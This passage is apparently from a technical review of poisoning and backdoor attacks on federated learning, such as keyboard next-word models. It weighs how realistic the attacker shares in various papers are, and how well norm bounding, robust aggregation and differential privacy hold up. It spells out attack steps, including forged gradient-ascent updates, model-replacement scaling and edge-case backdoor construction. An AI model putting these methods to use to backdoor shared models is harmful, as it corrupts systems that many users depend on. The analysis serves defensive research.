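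How often researchers schedule an attacker to take part is a larger problem than the regularity of the schedule. One attacker every f rounds, with n clients per round, corresponds to a malicious share of 1/(fn), so the same schedule implies very different shares in rounds of different sizes. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), a paper on backdoors for rare inputs, used 10 clients per round in three of its five tasks and 100 in its largest task, which had 80,000 clients.

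| Setting | Clients per round | M implied by one attacker in every round | M implied by one in every tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Sentiment140 simulations | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Digit simulation with 3,383 clients | 30 | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| Reddit next-word simulation | 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gboard, 2023 | 6,500 | 0.015% | 0.0015% |

One attacker per round is therefore close to the ceiling for forged updates in Gboard, but in a simulation with ten clients it is a thousand times that ceiling. The attacker in the simulation also supplies a tenth of the average, compared with 1/6,500 in Gboard. An experiment with a realistic attack schedule is still unrealistic if its rounds have far too few clients.

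Attacks also differ in how well they last between the attacker's appearances. *Venomancer* (2024) reports that its backdoor still worked on more than 90 percent of attempts on all four image datasets when the interval between appearances grew from one round to ten. The attack in *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) remained effective at intervals of up to eight rounds but weakened sharply at 16. Magnifying the attacker's updates restored much of the effect, though norm bounding would limit the magnification. Such weaknesses matter more under random selection, which sometimes produces long gaps. An attacker who appears in one round out of eight on average will wait more than 16 rounds about 12 percent of the time.

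*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* presents an attack designed for these irregular gaps. Before sending an update, the attacker simulates several rounds of honest training and looks for a change that will survive them. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly divided data, an older attack averaged 64 percent success after its last malicious update when it struck in consecutive rounds and 48 percent when it struck in random rounds. The new attack averaged 68 percent with consecutive rounds and 74 percent with random ones. The number of attacks differed between the consecutive and random tests in some tasks, so the comparison between them is rough, but the new attack's advantage over the older one was clearly larger with random rounds.

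Even this test gave the attacker many opportunities. It placed a malicious client in 100 of the first 500 rounds, and with ten clients per round, 2 percent of the updates in that period were malicious. At M = 0.01 percent, random selection would pick a malicious client 0.5 times on average in those 500 rounds, instead of 100.

Infrequent selection matters most for attacks that build up over many rounds. *RoFL* (2021) found that an attacker present in every round could slowly plant a backdoor on rare inputs despite a norm bound, reaching 50 percent success after 75 rounds on one image task and 500 on another. With 50 clients per round and M at 0.01 percent, an attacker would need about 15,000 rounds to be selected 75 times, and 100,000 to be selected 500 times. With 5,000 clients per round, 75 selections would take 150 rounds, but each would count for a hundredth as much.

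## Experiments on lowering accuracy with few malicious clients

Because the server selects clients at random, a handful of malicious clients should do little harm once it clips updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this by training models under attack, with as few as 0.01 percent of clients malicious. Their experiments are the main evidence for the claim that defenses that need little computation are enough, but they cover only untargeted poisoning.

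### The simulated systems

Companies keep their federated training data private, so the experiments used three public datasets. One of them, FEMNIST, contains digits and letters handwritten by 3,400 people. To get more clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues split each writer's images into ten uneven parts and treated each part as a client. They also divided the other two datasets unevenly among clients, so that clients held different mixtures of classes.

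| Dataset | Task | N | Average examples per client | n | Rounds | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 62 handwritten characters | 34,000 | about 20 | 50 | 500 | 82.4% |
| CIFAR10 | Photographs in 10 classes | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6% |
| Purchase | Shoppers of 100 types | 5,000 | about 37 | 25 | 500 | 81.2% |

For each attack, they recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round and subtracted it from the highest accuracy without an attack.

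### Flipping labels

The data poisoners in these experiments gave training examples wrong labels. In the static version, the attacker numbers the C classes from 0 to C − 1 and, when C is even, changes each label y to C − 1 − y. With ten digits, a 3 becomes a 6 and a 0 becomes a 9. In the dynamic version, the attacker trains a separate model on the compromised clients' honest data and gives each example the label to which this model assigns the lowest probability. Neither version was always stronger, so Shejwalkar and colleagues tried both. The dynamic version did less damage when the attacker's model had a different structure from the shared one, as it probably would in practice.

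The attacker also decides how many mislabelled examples to give each client. A FEMNIST client goes through its data five times in batches of ten, so an honest client with 20 images takes ten training steps. A client with 20,000 images takes 10,000 steps, and its update is much larger. To make plain averaging fail, the attacker pooled the data of all the compromised clients and created more examples by adding random noise. Each compromised client then held 20,000 examples on FEMNIST and Purchase and 50,000 on CIFAR10, the size of the entire CIFAR10 training set.

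Attacking Multi-Krum requires the opposite approach. Multi-Krum discarded most poisoned updates if the malicious client had trained on even slightly more data than an honest one, and it accepted most of them only when the poisoned dataset was reduced to about ten examples.

### Projected gradient ascent

Shejwalkar and colleagues designed projected gradient ascent, an attack that uses forged updates. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Each training step replaces the current parameters θ with θ − ηg, where g is the slope of the loss at θ and η here is the client's own step size. The attacker uses θ + ηg instead, which makes the model worse.

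Suppose the model has one parameter, θ, which is now 2, and the loss is (θ − 3)², so the best value is 3. The slope at 2 is −2. With a step size of 0.1, an honest client moves θ to 2.2, while the attacker moves it to 1.8, an update of −0.2. If the server clips updates at 0.5, the attacker can scale its update to −0.5 without it being clipped.

The full attack has four steps:

1. The attacker computes honest updates from the good data on the compromised clients, to learn what the server expects.
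2. Starting from the current shared model, the attacker takes many uphill steps on good data and subtracts the starting model from the result. This gives a harmful update u.
3. The attacker rescales u to the average length of the honest updates, or to the threshold τ if the server uses norm bounding.
4. The attacker tries a range of multipliers γ and keeps the one that does most to shift the server's result.

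If f is the server's aggregation rule, the last step looks for the γ that maximises

‖f(γu, …, γu, honest updates) − mean of the honest updates‖

Against Multi-Krum, the attacker instead picks the largest γ at which the rule still accepts every forged update. Against norm bounding, the attacker doesn't need to search, because it knows τ and sends an update of exactly that length. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies u by a huge number, such as 10²⁰.

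These assumptions favor the attacker, since a real one might know neither the rule nor the threshold. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran three earlier attacks, including the one by Fang and colleagues, and found that their own did more damage.

### Results with a defense in place

The table combines the results at the rates the researchers consider practical, which are 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for forged updates. The range for plain averaging covers all three datasets.

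| Server's rule | CIFAR10 accuracy without attack | Points lost at practical rates | Points lost after 5,000 rounds at M = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | 0.1 to 10 | – |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | under 1 | under 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | under 1 | none |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | under 1 | none |

The losses of under 1 point at M = 0.01 percent are weaker evidence than the results at M = 1 percent. At 0.01 percent, the server would select a malicious client only two or three times in an entire FEMNIST or CIFAR10 run, and almost any limit on update size would make so few forged updates harmless. At 1 percent, the server would receive about 250 forged updates in each of those runs, and the defended models still lost less than 1 point in most settings.

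The run of 5,000 rounds tested whether an attacker could gradually overcome a defense. Accuracy under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean kept rising, while norm bounding lost up to 5 points. The forged updates could push the model by a total of 5,000 × 0.001τ = 5τ, according to the formula for an attacker's expected influence. A run of 500 rounds at M = 1 percent allows the same total but lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

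The difference probably arose because honest updates got shorter late in training while forged ones stayed at τ, as in the tests with fake clients. In the CIFAR10 experiments, the clients' step size falls by 0.05 percent each round, so by round 5,000 it would be about 8 percent of its starting value. Even with a fixed τ, an attacker at the 0.01 percent ceiling would have only a tenth of the influence that caused the loss.

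Shejwalkar and colleagues define Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean so that the server knows how many of the clients in each round are malicious and sets the rule accordingly. This gave both rules an advantage in these tests, because a real server would have to guess the number, and guessing too high would discard honest updates. Norm bounding does not need this number.

The more elaborate rules also showed no advantage at M = 10 percent, although in theory they protect against up to about 25 percent malicious clients. On FEMNIST, attacks lowered accuracy more with the trimmed mean than with norm bounding, and on CIFAR10 the two did about equally badly.

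### What each defense costs to run

Shejwalkar and colleagues also compare how much computing time each rule takes at the server. For a model with d parameters and n clients per round, they list the time as proportional to d for plain averaging and norm bounding, dn log n for the trimmed mean, and dn² for Multi-Krum. They conclude that with up to 5,000 clients per round, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum take too much computing time for production systems.

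The comparison slightly understates the computation norm bounding needs. The server has to measure all n updates, so the total is proportional to dn. Multi-Krum still needs far more. In a round of 5,000 clients, norm bounding measures 5,000 lengths, while Multi-Krum measures the distance between every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million distances.

The argument is less convincing for the trimmed mean. Sorting 5,000 values takes roughly 12 comparisons per value, which a large company's servers could handle. Memory is probably the bigger obstacle. With norm bounding, the server can clip each update as it arrives, add it to a running total and delete it. A straightforward trimmed mean needs all 5,000 updates at once, which take up about 200 gigabytes for a model with 10 million four-byte parameters.

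### Limiting how much data a client can use

The effect of data poisoning depended on the size of the poisoned datasets, which Shejwalkar and colleagues varied from 1 to 10,000 times the size of the average honest client's dataset. On FEMNIST and CIFAR10, the loss of accuracy was negligible under every aggregation rule, including plain averaging, even when poisoned clients had 1,000 times the average amount of data and made up 1 percent of the population. The effect under plain averaging differed between datasets, so this result does not extend to every task.

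A cap at their practical limit of 100 times the average would allow 2,000 images per client on FEMNIST, and an operator could set it much lower without affecting many honest users. Such a cap does nothing against a forger, but they conclude that it is a highly effective defense against untargeted data poisoning, with no need for robust aggregation.

Requiring each client to have a minimum amount of data may also help. Under norm bounding, attacks at M = 1 percent did more damage when CIFAR10 was split among 5,000 clients with 10 images each than among 1,000 clients with 50 each. Honest clients with very little data produce poorer updates, which do less to offset the forged ones. However, this requirement would exclude people who use the app only occasionally.

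### Conflicting figures for plain averaging

The paper's boldest claim is that even plain averaging is highly robust at practical rates. Its introduction supports the claim with these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, M = 0.1% | Forged updates, M = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

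The introduction's figures therefore imply that forged updates lower accuracy on FEMNIST by 10 points. The results section reports a loss of about 2 points from forged updates and about 5 from data poisoning, so the two passages rank the attacks in opposite order. Shejwalkar and colleagues left the introduction's figures unchanged in the version they published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. The tests of dataset size give a third result for data poisoning on FEMNIST. The 5-point loss came from 20,000 examples, about 1,000 times the average client's data, but those tests showed almost no effect at that size.

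Chance may explain part of the disagreement over forged updates, because the recorded accuracy under plain averaging depends on when the server first selects a forger. With 50 clients per round and M at 0.01 percent, the server selects a forger within the first 50 rounds in about 22 percent of runs, and never selects one in about 8 percent. Accuracy could easily differ by 8 points between two runs of the same experiment, so a reliable figure would require averaging many runs.

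The conclusion depends on which figures are used. Elsewhere in the paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a fall in FEMNIST accuracy from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent would be significant for a production system, because a competitor could profit from it. By that standard, a loss of 2 points is minor, but losses of 9 or 10 points on two of the three tasks are serious. These figures do not affect the results for norm bounding.

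### Simulating a tenth of a client

At M = 0.01 percent, a population of 34,000 contains 3.4 malicious clients, a population of 5,000 contains 0.5, and a population of 1,000 contains 0.1. The paper does not explain how the simulations handled these fractions.

Each place in a round may have had a 0.0001 probability of going to a malicious client, whatever the population size, which would be a sensible way to imitate a much larger system. The CIFAR10 server would then first select a malicious client after 400 of its 1,000 rounds on average, which fits the modest loss of 3.7 points in accuracy.

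The alternative is to round up to one malicious client. The actual M would then be 0.1 percent, and the server would first select that client after about 40 rounds. The model would probably still have been far from its final accuracy by then, so the loss should have been much larger. Rounding down to zero would have produced no attack.

The reported numbers are therefore evidence for the first method, but not proof. The problem disappears at M = 1 percent, or 10 clients on CIFAR10, 50 on Purchase and 340 on FEMNIST. Readers who distrust the fractional cases can rely on those results for the three defenses, but not for plain averaging, which appears robust only when few clients forge updates.

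### The best model and the last one

Under plain averaging, an update multiplied by 10²⁰ would make the final model useless. Recording the highest accuracy reached in any round hides this damage, so the metric is appropriate only if the operator saves earlier versions of the model, can tell which is best, and releases that one.

A chapter of Shejwalkar's dissertation on a new defense leaves plain averaging out of the comparison because even one malicious client can jeopardize it. The next chapter, based on the experiments described here, presents averaging as robust. The two statements are compatible only if clients that forge updates are rare and the operator can restore an earlier model.

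Cao and Gong's objection about late selection rests on this weakness. They say the sceptics rely partly on later honest rounds to repair the damage from a compromised client, but there is no time for that if the client is picked near the end of training.

The objection is even stronger than stated when forged updates are very large, because selecting a malicious client early in training damages the final model as much as selecting one late. Timing matters mainly for smaller forged updates, since training could recover from them.

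An operator has three ways to respond. Clipping is the simplest, and it limits a late update as much as an early one.

The operator can also test the model after each round on examples with known answers and reject any round that makes it much worse. An update multiplied by 10²⁰ would fail this test. A careful attacker could choose a smaller multiplier that lowers accuracy by only a percentage point or two, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between rounds. A keyboard company also doesn't have its users' text on its servers, so it would have to use public text or run the tests on users' phones, some of which might belong to the attacker.

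Rollback, the third option, restores the last good version of the model and continues training from there. How well it works depends on the number of clients per round. Suppose forgers always send obviously ruinous updates and the operator discards every round that contains one. At M = 0.01 percent, training then takes only 0.5 percent longer with 50 clients per round, but almost twice as long with Gboard's 6,500. At M = 0.1 percent, only about one in 670 rounds of Gboard's size would be free of forgers, and training would be practically impossible.

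Clipping avoids this cost, and an operator who can afford frequent validation can usually afford to clip updates as well.

### Small classification tasks

In all three tasks, the model chooses among at most 100 classes, whereas a keyboard model chooses among thousands of words. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose image and shopping data partly because earlier work on untargeted attacks had used them. They say attacks on defended FEMNIST models had so little effect because FEMNIST is an easy task.

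Part of the finding should carry over to language models, because norm bounding limits how far an attacker can move a model, whatever its task. But these experiments measured how much accuracy falls for a given movement only in small image and shopping models. Flipping labels also has no exact equivalent on a keyboard, where the next word in the text serves as the label. An attacker would have to type misleading sequences of words, and a phone's owner can type only a limited number of them.

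### Later attacks described as realistic

Two later papers report attacks that are effective under practical constraints. The attack in *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) leaves every example and label correct and changes only which examples a malicious client trains on. A separate model scores each example's difficulty. In the simpler version, the client trains only on a small pool of the hardest examples, 64 in the main experiments. The other version uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find the level of difficulty that does the most harm. In both, the shared model adapts to unusual examples and gets worse at ordinary ones. The updates are hard for a filter to recognise because they come from real training on real data.

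The simulation had 100 clients, and the server chose 10 of them in each of 250 rounds. With 10 percent of clients compromised, the attack lowered a small CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 59.1 percent to 39.8 percent under plain averaging. It lowered accuracy by about 10 points under the trimmed mean and 9 under Krum. With 5 percent of clients compromised, the drop under plain averaging was 8.6 points instead of 19.3.

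Liu and colleagues say they follow the practical settings of Shejwalkar and colleagues, and they reproduce the latter's table of recommended ranges. But their copy lists the limit on malicious clients for data poisoning as 10 percent, while the original lists 0.1 percent. With only 100 clients, they could not have tested any percentage between 0 and 1.

The attack also needs more access than the term "data poisoning" suggests, because changing how a client samples its data means altering its training software. An attacker who can do that can also forge model updates, so the applicable limit on the share of malicious clients is 0.01 percent. The tested rates are 500 to 1,000 times higher. An attacker who can't alter the software might achieve part of the effect by deleting the easy examples from a phone.

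*XFED* (April 2026) simulates larger populations, one of 50,000 clients with 500 chosen per round and another of 10,000 with 100 chosen per round. By default, 20 percent of clients are malicious. Each malicious client computes an honest update and then pushes it in the opposite direction, by an amount meant to stay within the normal variation between clients. It estimates this amount from how much the shared model changed in recent rounds, so it does not need to communicate with other clients.

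This estimate assumes that every compromised client receives the model in every round. In a cross-device system, a phone normally receives the model only when the server selects that phone. In the simulation with 10,000 clients and 500 rounds, each client would be selected five times on average, about 100 rounds apart. A real phone could compare those few versions, but the differences between them would not show how the model normally changes from one round to the next.

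The table shows the losses that each paper's own attack, in its most damaging version, caused in one experiment under plain averaging and the trimmed mean:

| Experiment | N | n | M | Points lost, plain averaging | Points lost, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, CIFAR10, forged updates | 1,000 | 25 | 0.01% | 3.7 | under 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 19.3 | 10.1 |
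| *XFED*, Purchase | 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 70.7 | 61.0 |

*XFED* improves on the other two papers by reporting average accuracy over the last tenth of training instead of accuracy in the best round. It explicitly rejects the view that plain averaging is enough, and its results support this when attackers are numerous. It recommends Multi-Krum if fewer than 20 percent of clients are malicious, or preferably FLTrust, a defense in which the server trains on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in the same direction as its own. FLTrust limited the accuracy loss from *XFED*'s attack on Purchase to 2.9 points, but it depends on a representative trusted dataset. In another test on Purchase, accuracy without any attack fell from 73.9 to 61.9 percent when 70 percent of the trusted examples came from a single class.

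Neither paper overturns the finding for small attackers. Liu and colleagues tested no malicious-client rate below 5 percent and did not test norm bounding. *XFED* tests rates as low as 1 percent, but includes clipping only as part of a defense that also sorts updates into two groups and discards the smaller one. Accuracy on Purchase fell 70.8 points under that defense at M = 20 percent, where clipping alone would allow the attackers 2,000 times the influence they have at 0.01 percent. The 10,000-client simulation in *XFED* is large enough to test the sceptics' claim directly, with norm bounding as the only defense and one malicious client (M = 0.01 percent).

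## Experiments on norm bounding against backdoors

A backdoor changes a model's answers only on inputs that the attacker chose. Planting one may take less influence than lowering the model's overall accuracy, so the results for untargeted poisoning do not show whether norm bounding also stops backdoors. Other researchers have tested norm bounding against backdoors, mostly with many more malicious clients than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

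### Replacing the shared model in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed an attack called model replacement. The attacker starts from the current shared model θ and trains a complete model X, which does the normal task well but also contains the backdoor. Small training steps keep X close to θ. If the attacker sent the plain difference X − θ, averaging over n clients would shrink it to 1/n of its size. The attacker therefore sends

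(n/η) · (X − θ)

where η is the server's step size. The server's own arithmetic cancels the factor n/η, so the new shared model is X plus whatever the honest clients contribute. Late in training, honest updates mostly cancel each other out, which leaves a model very close to X.

Suppose a parameter is 2, the backdoored model needs it to be 2.3, and the server averages updates from 100 clients with a step size of 1. The attacker sends an update of 30, which moves the parameter by 30/100 = 0.3, to 2.3. If the server clipped updates at 1.5, the attacker's update would move the parameter by only 0.015.

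The word-prediction test used posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". One attacker in a single round raised backdoor accuracy, the share of trigger inputs that get the attacker's answer, to almost 100 percent. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually, and accuracy on the main task did not fall.

The eight malicious clients that reached 50 percent were 0.01 percent of the population, which is Shejwalkar and colleagues' upper limit for forged updates. Together, they would have been selected only about once in the 100 rounds measured. Plain averaging is therefore unsafe against backdoors even when attackers are as rare as the critics expect. The paper is less consistent about how many malicious clients data poisoning needs, giving 400 in one passage and 2.5 percent, or about 2,000, in another.

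Bagdasaryan and colleagues then added clipping and noise, with 1,000 clients per round. The attacker scaled each update to fit under the clipping threshold. The attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the clients in the round, or 5 percent. They call this realistic because federated learning is meant to work with untrusted devices. But a typical round would include 50 malicious clients only if M were about 5 percent, which is 500 times the critics' ceiling of 0.01 percent. At that ceiling, a round would include 0.1 malicious clients on average. The test measured the model after one round, so it does not show what an attacker with fewer clients could achieve over many rounds.

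Some backdoors fit under a norm threshold more easily than others. Before clipping, the update for the backdoor sentence "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious" had a norm of 26.7, compared with 89.5 for the same sentence ending in "is palatable". The model needs a smaller change when the trigger contains rare words or the target is a common word. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that stopping the attack required thresholds so low and noise so high that accuracy on the main task fell greatly.

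### A more favourable result on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2019. They simulated 3,383 clients, each holding roughly 100 digits handwritten by one person, from the EMNIST dataset. In each round, 30 clients trained for five passes over their own data. The attacker used about 300 images to try to make the model classify 7s by 30 particular writers as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s, and training on them counteracts the backdoor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image tests, only the attacker had images with the backdoor feature.

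One version of the attack was ordinary model replacement. The other respected the server's threshold τ:

1. The attacker trains on backdoored and ordinary images, starting from the shared model.
2. Whenever the result strays further than τ/β from the shared model, the attacker pulls it back to that distance.
3. The attacker multiplies the remaining difference by β, which gives an update no longer than τ.

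The factor β offsets the averaging. It equals 30 when there are 30 equally weighted clients and the step size is 1. Thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 therefore capped one client's change to the global model at a norm of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round.

Sun and colleagues tested populations in which 3.3 or 0.33 percent of clients were malicious. They found that the backdoor became less successful once the malicious share fell below 1 percent.

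The experiments compared thresholds with one attacker in every round. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) report in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* that backdoor accuracy fell from 89 to 5 percent. A threshold of 5 was not enough alone, but it worked better when the server also added a little random noise, which did not hurt the main task much. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.025 (the paper's text calls this figure the variance). At a threshold of 10, the backdoor became less successful as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50.

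These results support the critics more strongly than the malicious shares suggest. The attacker's expected influence per round is at most mτ, which was 0.033 × 3, or about 0.1, in the test where the attack failed. At M = 0.01 percent, this limit would be 0.001 even with the loosest threshold of 10.

Sun and colleagues warn, however, that their attack may not be the best one under a norm bound. An attacker could directly compute the most harmful update the bound allows, or plan across several rounds. Later researchers designed backdoors to stay within the bound, so a threshold of 3 won't necessarily work against those backdoors just because it worked against this attack.

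### A partial check on text and photographs

Naseri and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with 2,400 clients and added three other tasks. One attacker took part in every round, so the attacker's share of participants varied with the size of the round. The noise in the last column is too weak for a useful privacy guarantee.

| Task | Attacker's share of each round | Threshold | Backdoor accuracy, no defense | With norm bounding | With bounding and weak noise |
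|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 4.2% (1 of 24) | 5 | 88% | 37% | 16% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 10% (1 of 10) | 10 | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Reddit next word | about 10% (1 of 10) | 10 | 78 to 83% | 60 to 70% | 55 to 60% |
| Sentiment140 tweets | about 1% (1 of 99) | 15 | 95% | 43% | 35% |

On the digits, clipping updates to a norm of 3 cut backdoor accuracy to 7 percent, close to the earlier result. On Reddit, the attacker planted three completions, such as "cheap" after "living in London is", and norm bounding reduced their success only slightly. Adding noise more than halved the backdoor accuracy that remained after clipping on the digits, but it helped little on Reddit.

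The Reddit result shows that a threshold can fail on a language model, but not that every threshold would. Clipping at 10 left main-task accuracy unchanged at about 20 percent, so Naseri and colleagues could probably have tried a lower threshold without losing much accuracy. A length of 10 also isn't comparable between the two models, because the Reddit model had 10 million parameters and its clients used a learning rate of 6, while the digit model was much smaller and its clients used 0.1.

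The figure for tweets also needs caution. The attacker wanted the model to label tweets containing "I feel great" as negative. Because the model has only two labels, some of those tweets would count as successes without any attack.

In a second Reddit test, 5 percent of all clients, or about 2,600 accounts, were malicious, and the server chose 100 clients per round. Norm bounding lowered backdoor accuracy from 76–82 percent to 56–63 percent. Halving the attacker's average share of a round made little difference when norm bounding was used. However, 5 percent is still 500 times the ceiling for forged updates.

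### Choosing the threshold

An operator wants a threshold τ just above the length of most honest updates. If those updates have length 2 and τ is also 2, a forged update can be no longer than an honest one. Lowering τ to 1 halves both kinds of update without reducing the attacker's relative influence. The attacker can't move the model as far in a given number of rounds, but the honest clients need more rounds to finish.

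Honest updates vary in length, so any threshold that restrains attackers tightly also shortens some honest updates. Clients with unusual data may lose the most, because the current model tends to fit their data poorly, which makes their updates longer. The overall loss of accuracy can be small. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standardised backdoor tests, found that norm clipping reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 74.8 to 73.3 percent with no attack under way. Taking the median of the updates instead reduced it to 54.1 percent.

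A fixed threshold grows looser as honest updates shrink during training. One alternative is to set τ in each round to the median length of that round's updates, which a small number of attackers can barely shift. This shortens about half of the honest updates by design, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected it because it greatly reduced accuracy. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared how many malicious clients each method could provably tolerate. A fixed threshold did best on handwritten digits, and the median did best on photographs and tweets.

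Sun and colleagues left open how to set the threshold and the noise. Operators of deployed keyboards clip for privacy, so when they choose these values they also have to balance accuracy against the noise that privacy requires.

### What differential privacy can guarantee

Clipping combined with enough noise gives a formal guarantee that holds whatever the attacker sends. Let D be the data of all clients, and D′ the same data after an attacker has taken over one of them. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the level of whole clients if, for every set E of possible models,

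Pr[training on D′ gives a model in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D gives a model in E] + δ

A smaller ε means one client can change the outcome less, and δ is a small extra allowance. If honest training has probability p of producing a model with a particular backdoor, a single attacker can raise that probability to at most e^ε · p + δ.

With k attackers, the limit becomes

e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

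The number of attackers is in the exponent, so the guarantee weakens quickly as attackers are added. Xie, Li and colleagues used ε = 0.63 and δ = 0.0029 in one of their digit tests. With those values and p = 1 percent, the probability can rise to at most 2.2 percent with one attacker, 4.4 percent with two and about 16 percent with four. With seven, the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer limits the probability.

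Xie, Li and colleagues also derive how many attackers cannot change the model's answer to a given input. If a is the model's expected confidence in its top answer and b its expected confidence in the runner-up, the answer is safe as long as k is below

K = (1/(2ε)) · ln[(a(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(b(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

Even a perfectly confident model, with a = 1 and b = 0, gives a K of only about 4.5 at these settings, so their experiment, which trained a model to distinguish 0s from 1s across 200 clients, certified at most about four attackers. Adding noise lowers ε, which can raise K, but it also makes the model less confident, which lowers K. The guarantee also applies to the expected confidence over random training runs, which they estimated from 1,000 models, whereas an operator normally releases only one.

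Four clients out of 200 is 2 percent, but the formula depends on the number of malicious clients rather than their share of the population. At the same ε, it would give no useful guarantee against 83 phones, which make up 0.01 percent of Gboard's Portuguese population. The proof therefore cannot rule out a backdoor planted by 83 phones, though it doesn't show that they could plant one. The guarantee also holds only if the server itself enforces the clipping.

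Experiments often show more protection than the proof guarantees. With ε at 3, Naseri and colleagues reduced backdoor accuracy on the digits to 6 percent, although under the formula, even one attacker could multiply the probability of a backdoor by 20. However, the noise lowered main-task accuracy to 78 percent, from 92 percent under attack with no defense. On tweets, a similar defense cut backdoor accuracy to 15 percent but left main-task accuracy at 55 percent, barely better than guessing between two labels.

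### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Dao and colleagues recently tested norm clipping against two backdoor strategies, giving the attacker 10 percent of clients. When the malicious clients attacked in one round with model replacement, clipping cut backdoor success from 99.4 to 0.0 percent on CIFAR10 and from 87.6 to 0.5 percent on handwritten characters. When they instead poisoned their data over 300 rounds without magnifying their updates, clipping hardly helped. Success with a fixed image pattern fell only from 58.2 to 48.9 percent on CIFAR10 and rose from 65.2 to 66.9 percent on handwritten characters.

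Clipping removes the benefit of magnification, but updates of ordinary length pass unchanged, so the attacker needs enough of them to compete with honest training. In the CIFAR10 test, with ten clients per round for 300 rounds, the server would receive about 300 malicious updates at M = 10 percent. At M = 0.01 percent, the expected number is 0.3. The failure of clipping at 10 percent is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform against much smaller attackers.

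One attack in the same benchmark, IBA, succeeded every time on CIFAR10 with or without clipping. It trains a generator to produce image changes that fool the model, and these changes worked up to 60 percent of the time before any poisoning. An aggregation rule cannot prevent those successes, because they exploit a weakness the unpoisoned model already has.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, isolated the effect of the number of attackers in 875 training runs, some with defenses. Using several attackers with the same trigger instead of one raised average backdoor success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. In one test, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the backdoor success of four attackers. The number of malicious updates that reach the server can therefore matter more than the number of clients sending them. Yet Lian and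 colleagues found that most of the 19 attack studies they reviewed report only the malicious population.

The strongest case against norm bounding comes from *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which assumes an attacker who sees every honest update before sending a forged one and also knows the server's rule and its settings. One malicious client out of 20 broke norm bounding at any threshold that left the model usable. This is a sensible worst case for designing a defense, but no ordinary phone sees thousands of other phones' updates, and one client in 20 is again 5 percent.

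*DOPA* (2025) comes closer to testing a small attacker, with one malicious client among 100, and includes clipping thresholds of 1.0 and 0.1. Its M of 1 percent is still a hundred times the ceiling. With ten clients per round, the attacker also supplies a tenth of the average whenever the server selects it, compared with 1/6,500 for one phone in a Gboard round.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that clipping alone will never stop every backdoor, because some are small enough to pass. They propose applying a filter or robust aggregation rule, then briefly training the model on clean data at the server, which tends to erase weakly planted backdoors. Their best combinations withstood every attack they tried. The server needed about 2,000 clean examples, slightly fewer than an average client held in their simulation. A keyboard company that cannot read its users' text would find it harder to get examples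 that represent what people type than to clip their updates.

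## Backdoors on rare inputs and backdoors that last

Norm bounding stops many backdoors partly because honest clients train on correctly labelled examples of the attacker's inputs, and their updates keep reversing the attacker's changes. This correction doesn't happen for inputs that honest clients never see. For example, if no honest client has photographs of one airline's planes, an attacker who has them can teach the model that those planes are trucks, using updates small enough to stay under the norm threshold.

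*Attack of the Tails* introduced this attack as the edge-case backdoor. It tested the explanation by giving honest clients some of the chosen inputs with correct labels. In all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as the honest clients' share of these inputs rose from 0 to 50 to 90 percent, but it was still fairly strong at 50 percent.

The number of clients that hold a rare input depends on the size of the population. A simulation of 200 clients would probably not contain a phrase that one person in 10,000 types. About 1,660 of the 16.6 million phones behind Gboard's Brazilian model would train on it. An attacker would control the same number of phones at Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling for forged updates.

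### Building an edge-case backdoor

Let P(x) be the probability of meeting input x in ordinary use. A set of examples is p-edge-case if P(x) ≤ p for every input in it, where p is small but greater than zero. The labels can be anything. The definition leaves out inputs that never occur, because defenders can detect those more easily.

An attacker can check whether candidate inputs are rare enough in three steps:

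1. Run ordinary examples through a trained network and record the output of its second-to-last layer.
2. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to these outputs, with one for each class.
3. Use the mixture to estimate how probable each candidate is, and drop the common ones.

The rare inputs in the five tasks came from web searches, tweets, an archive of handwriting and invented sentences.

| Task | N | n | Rare input | Attacker's answer |
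|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
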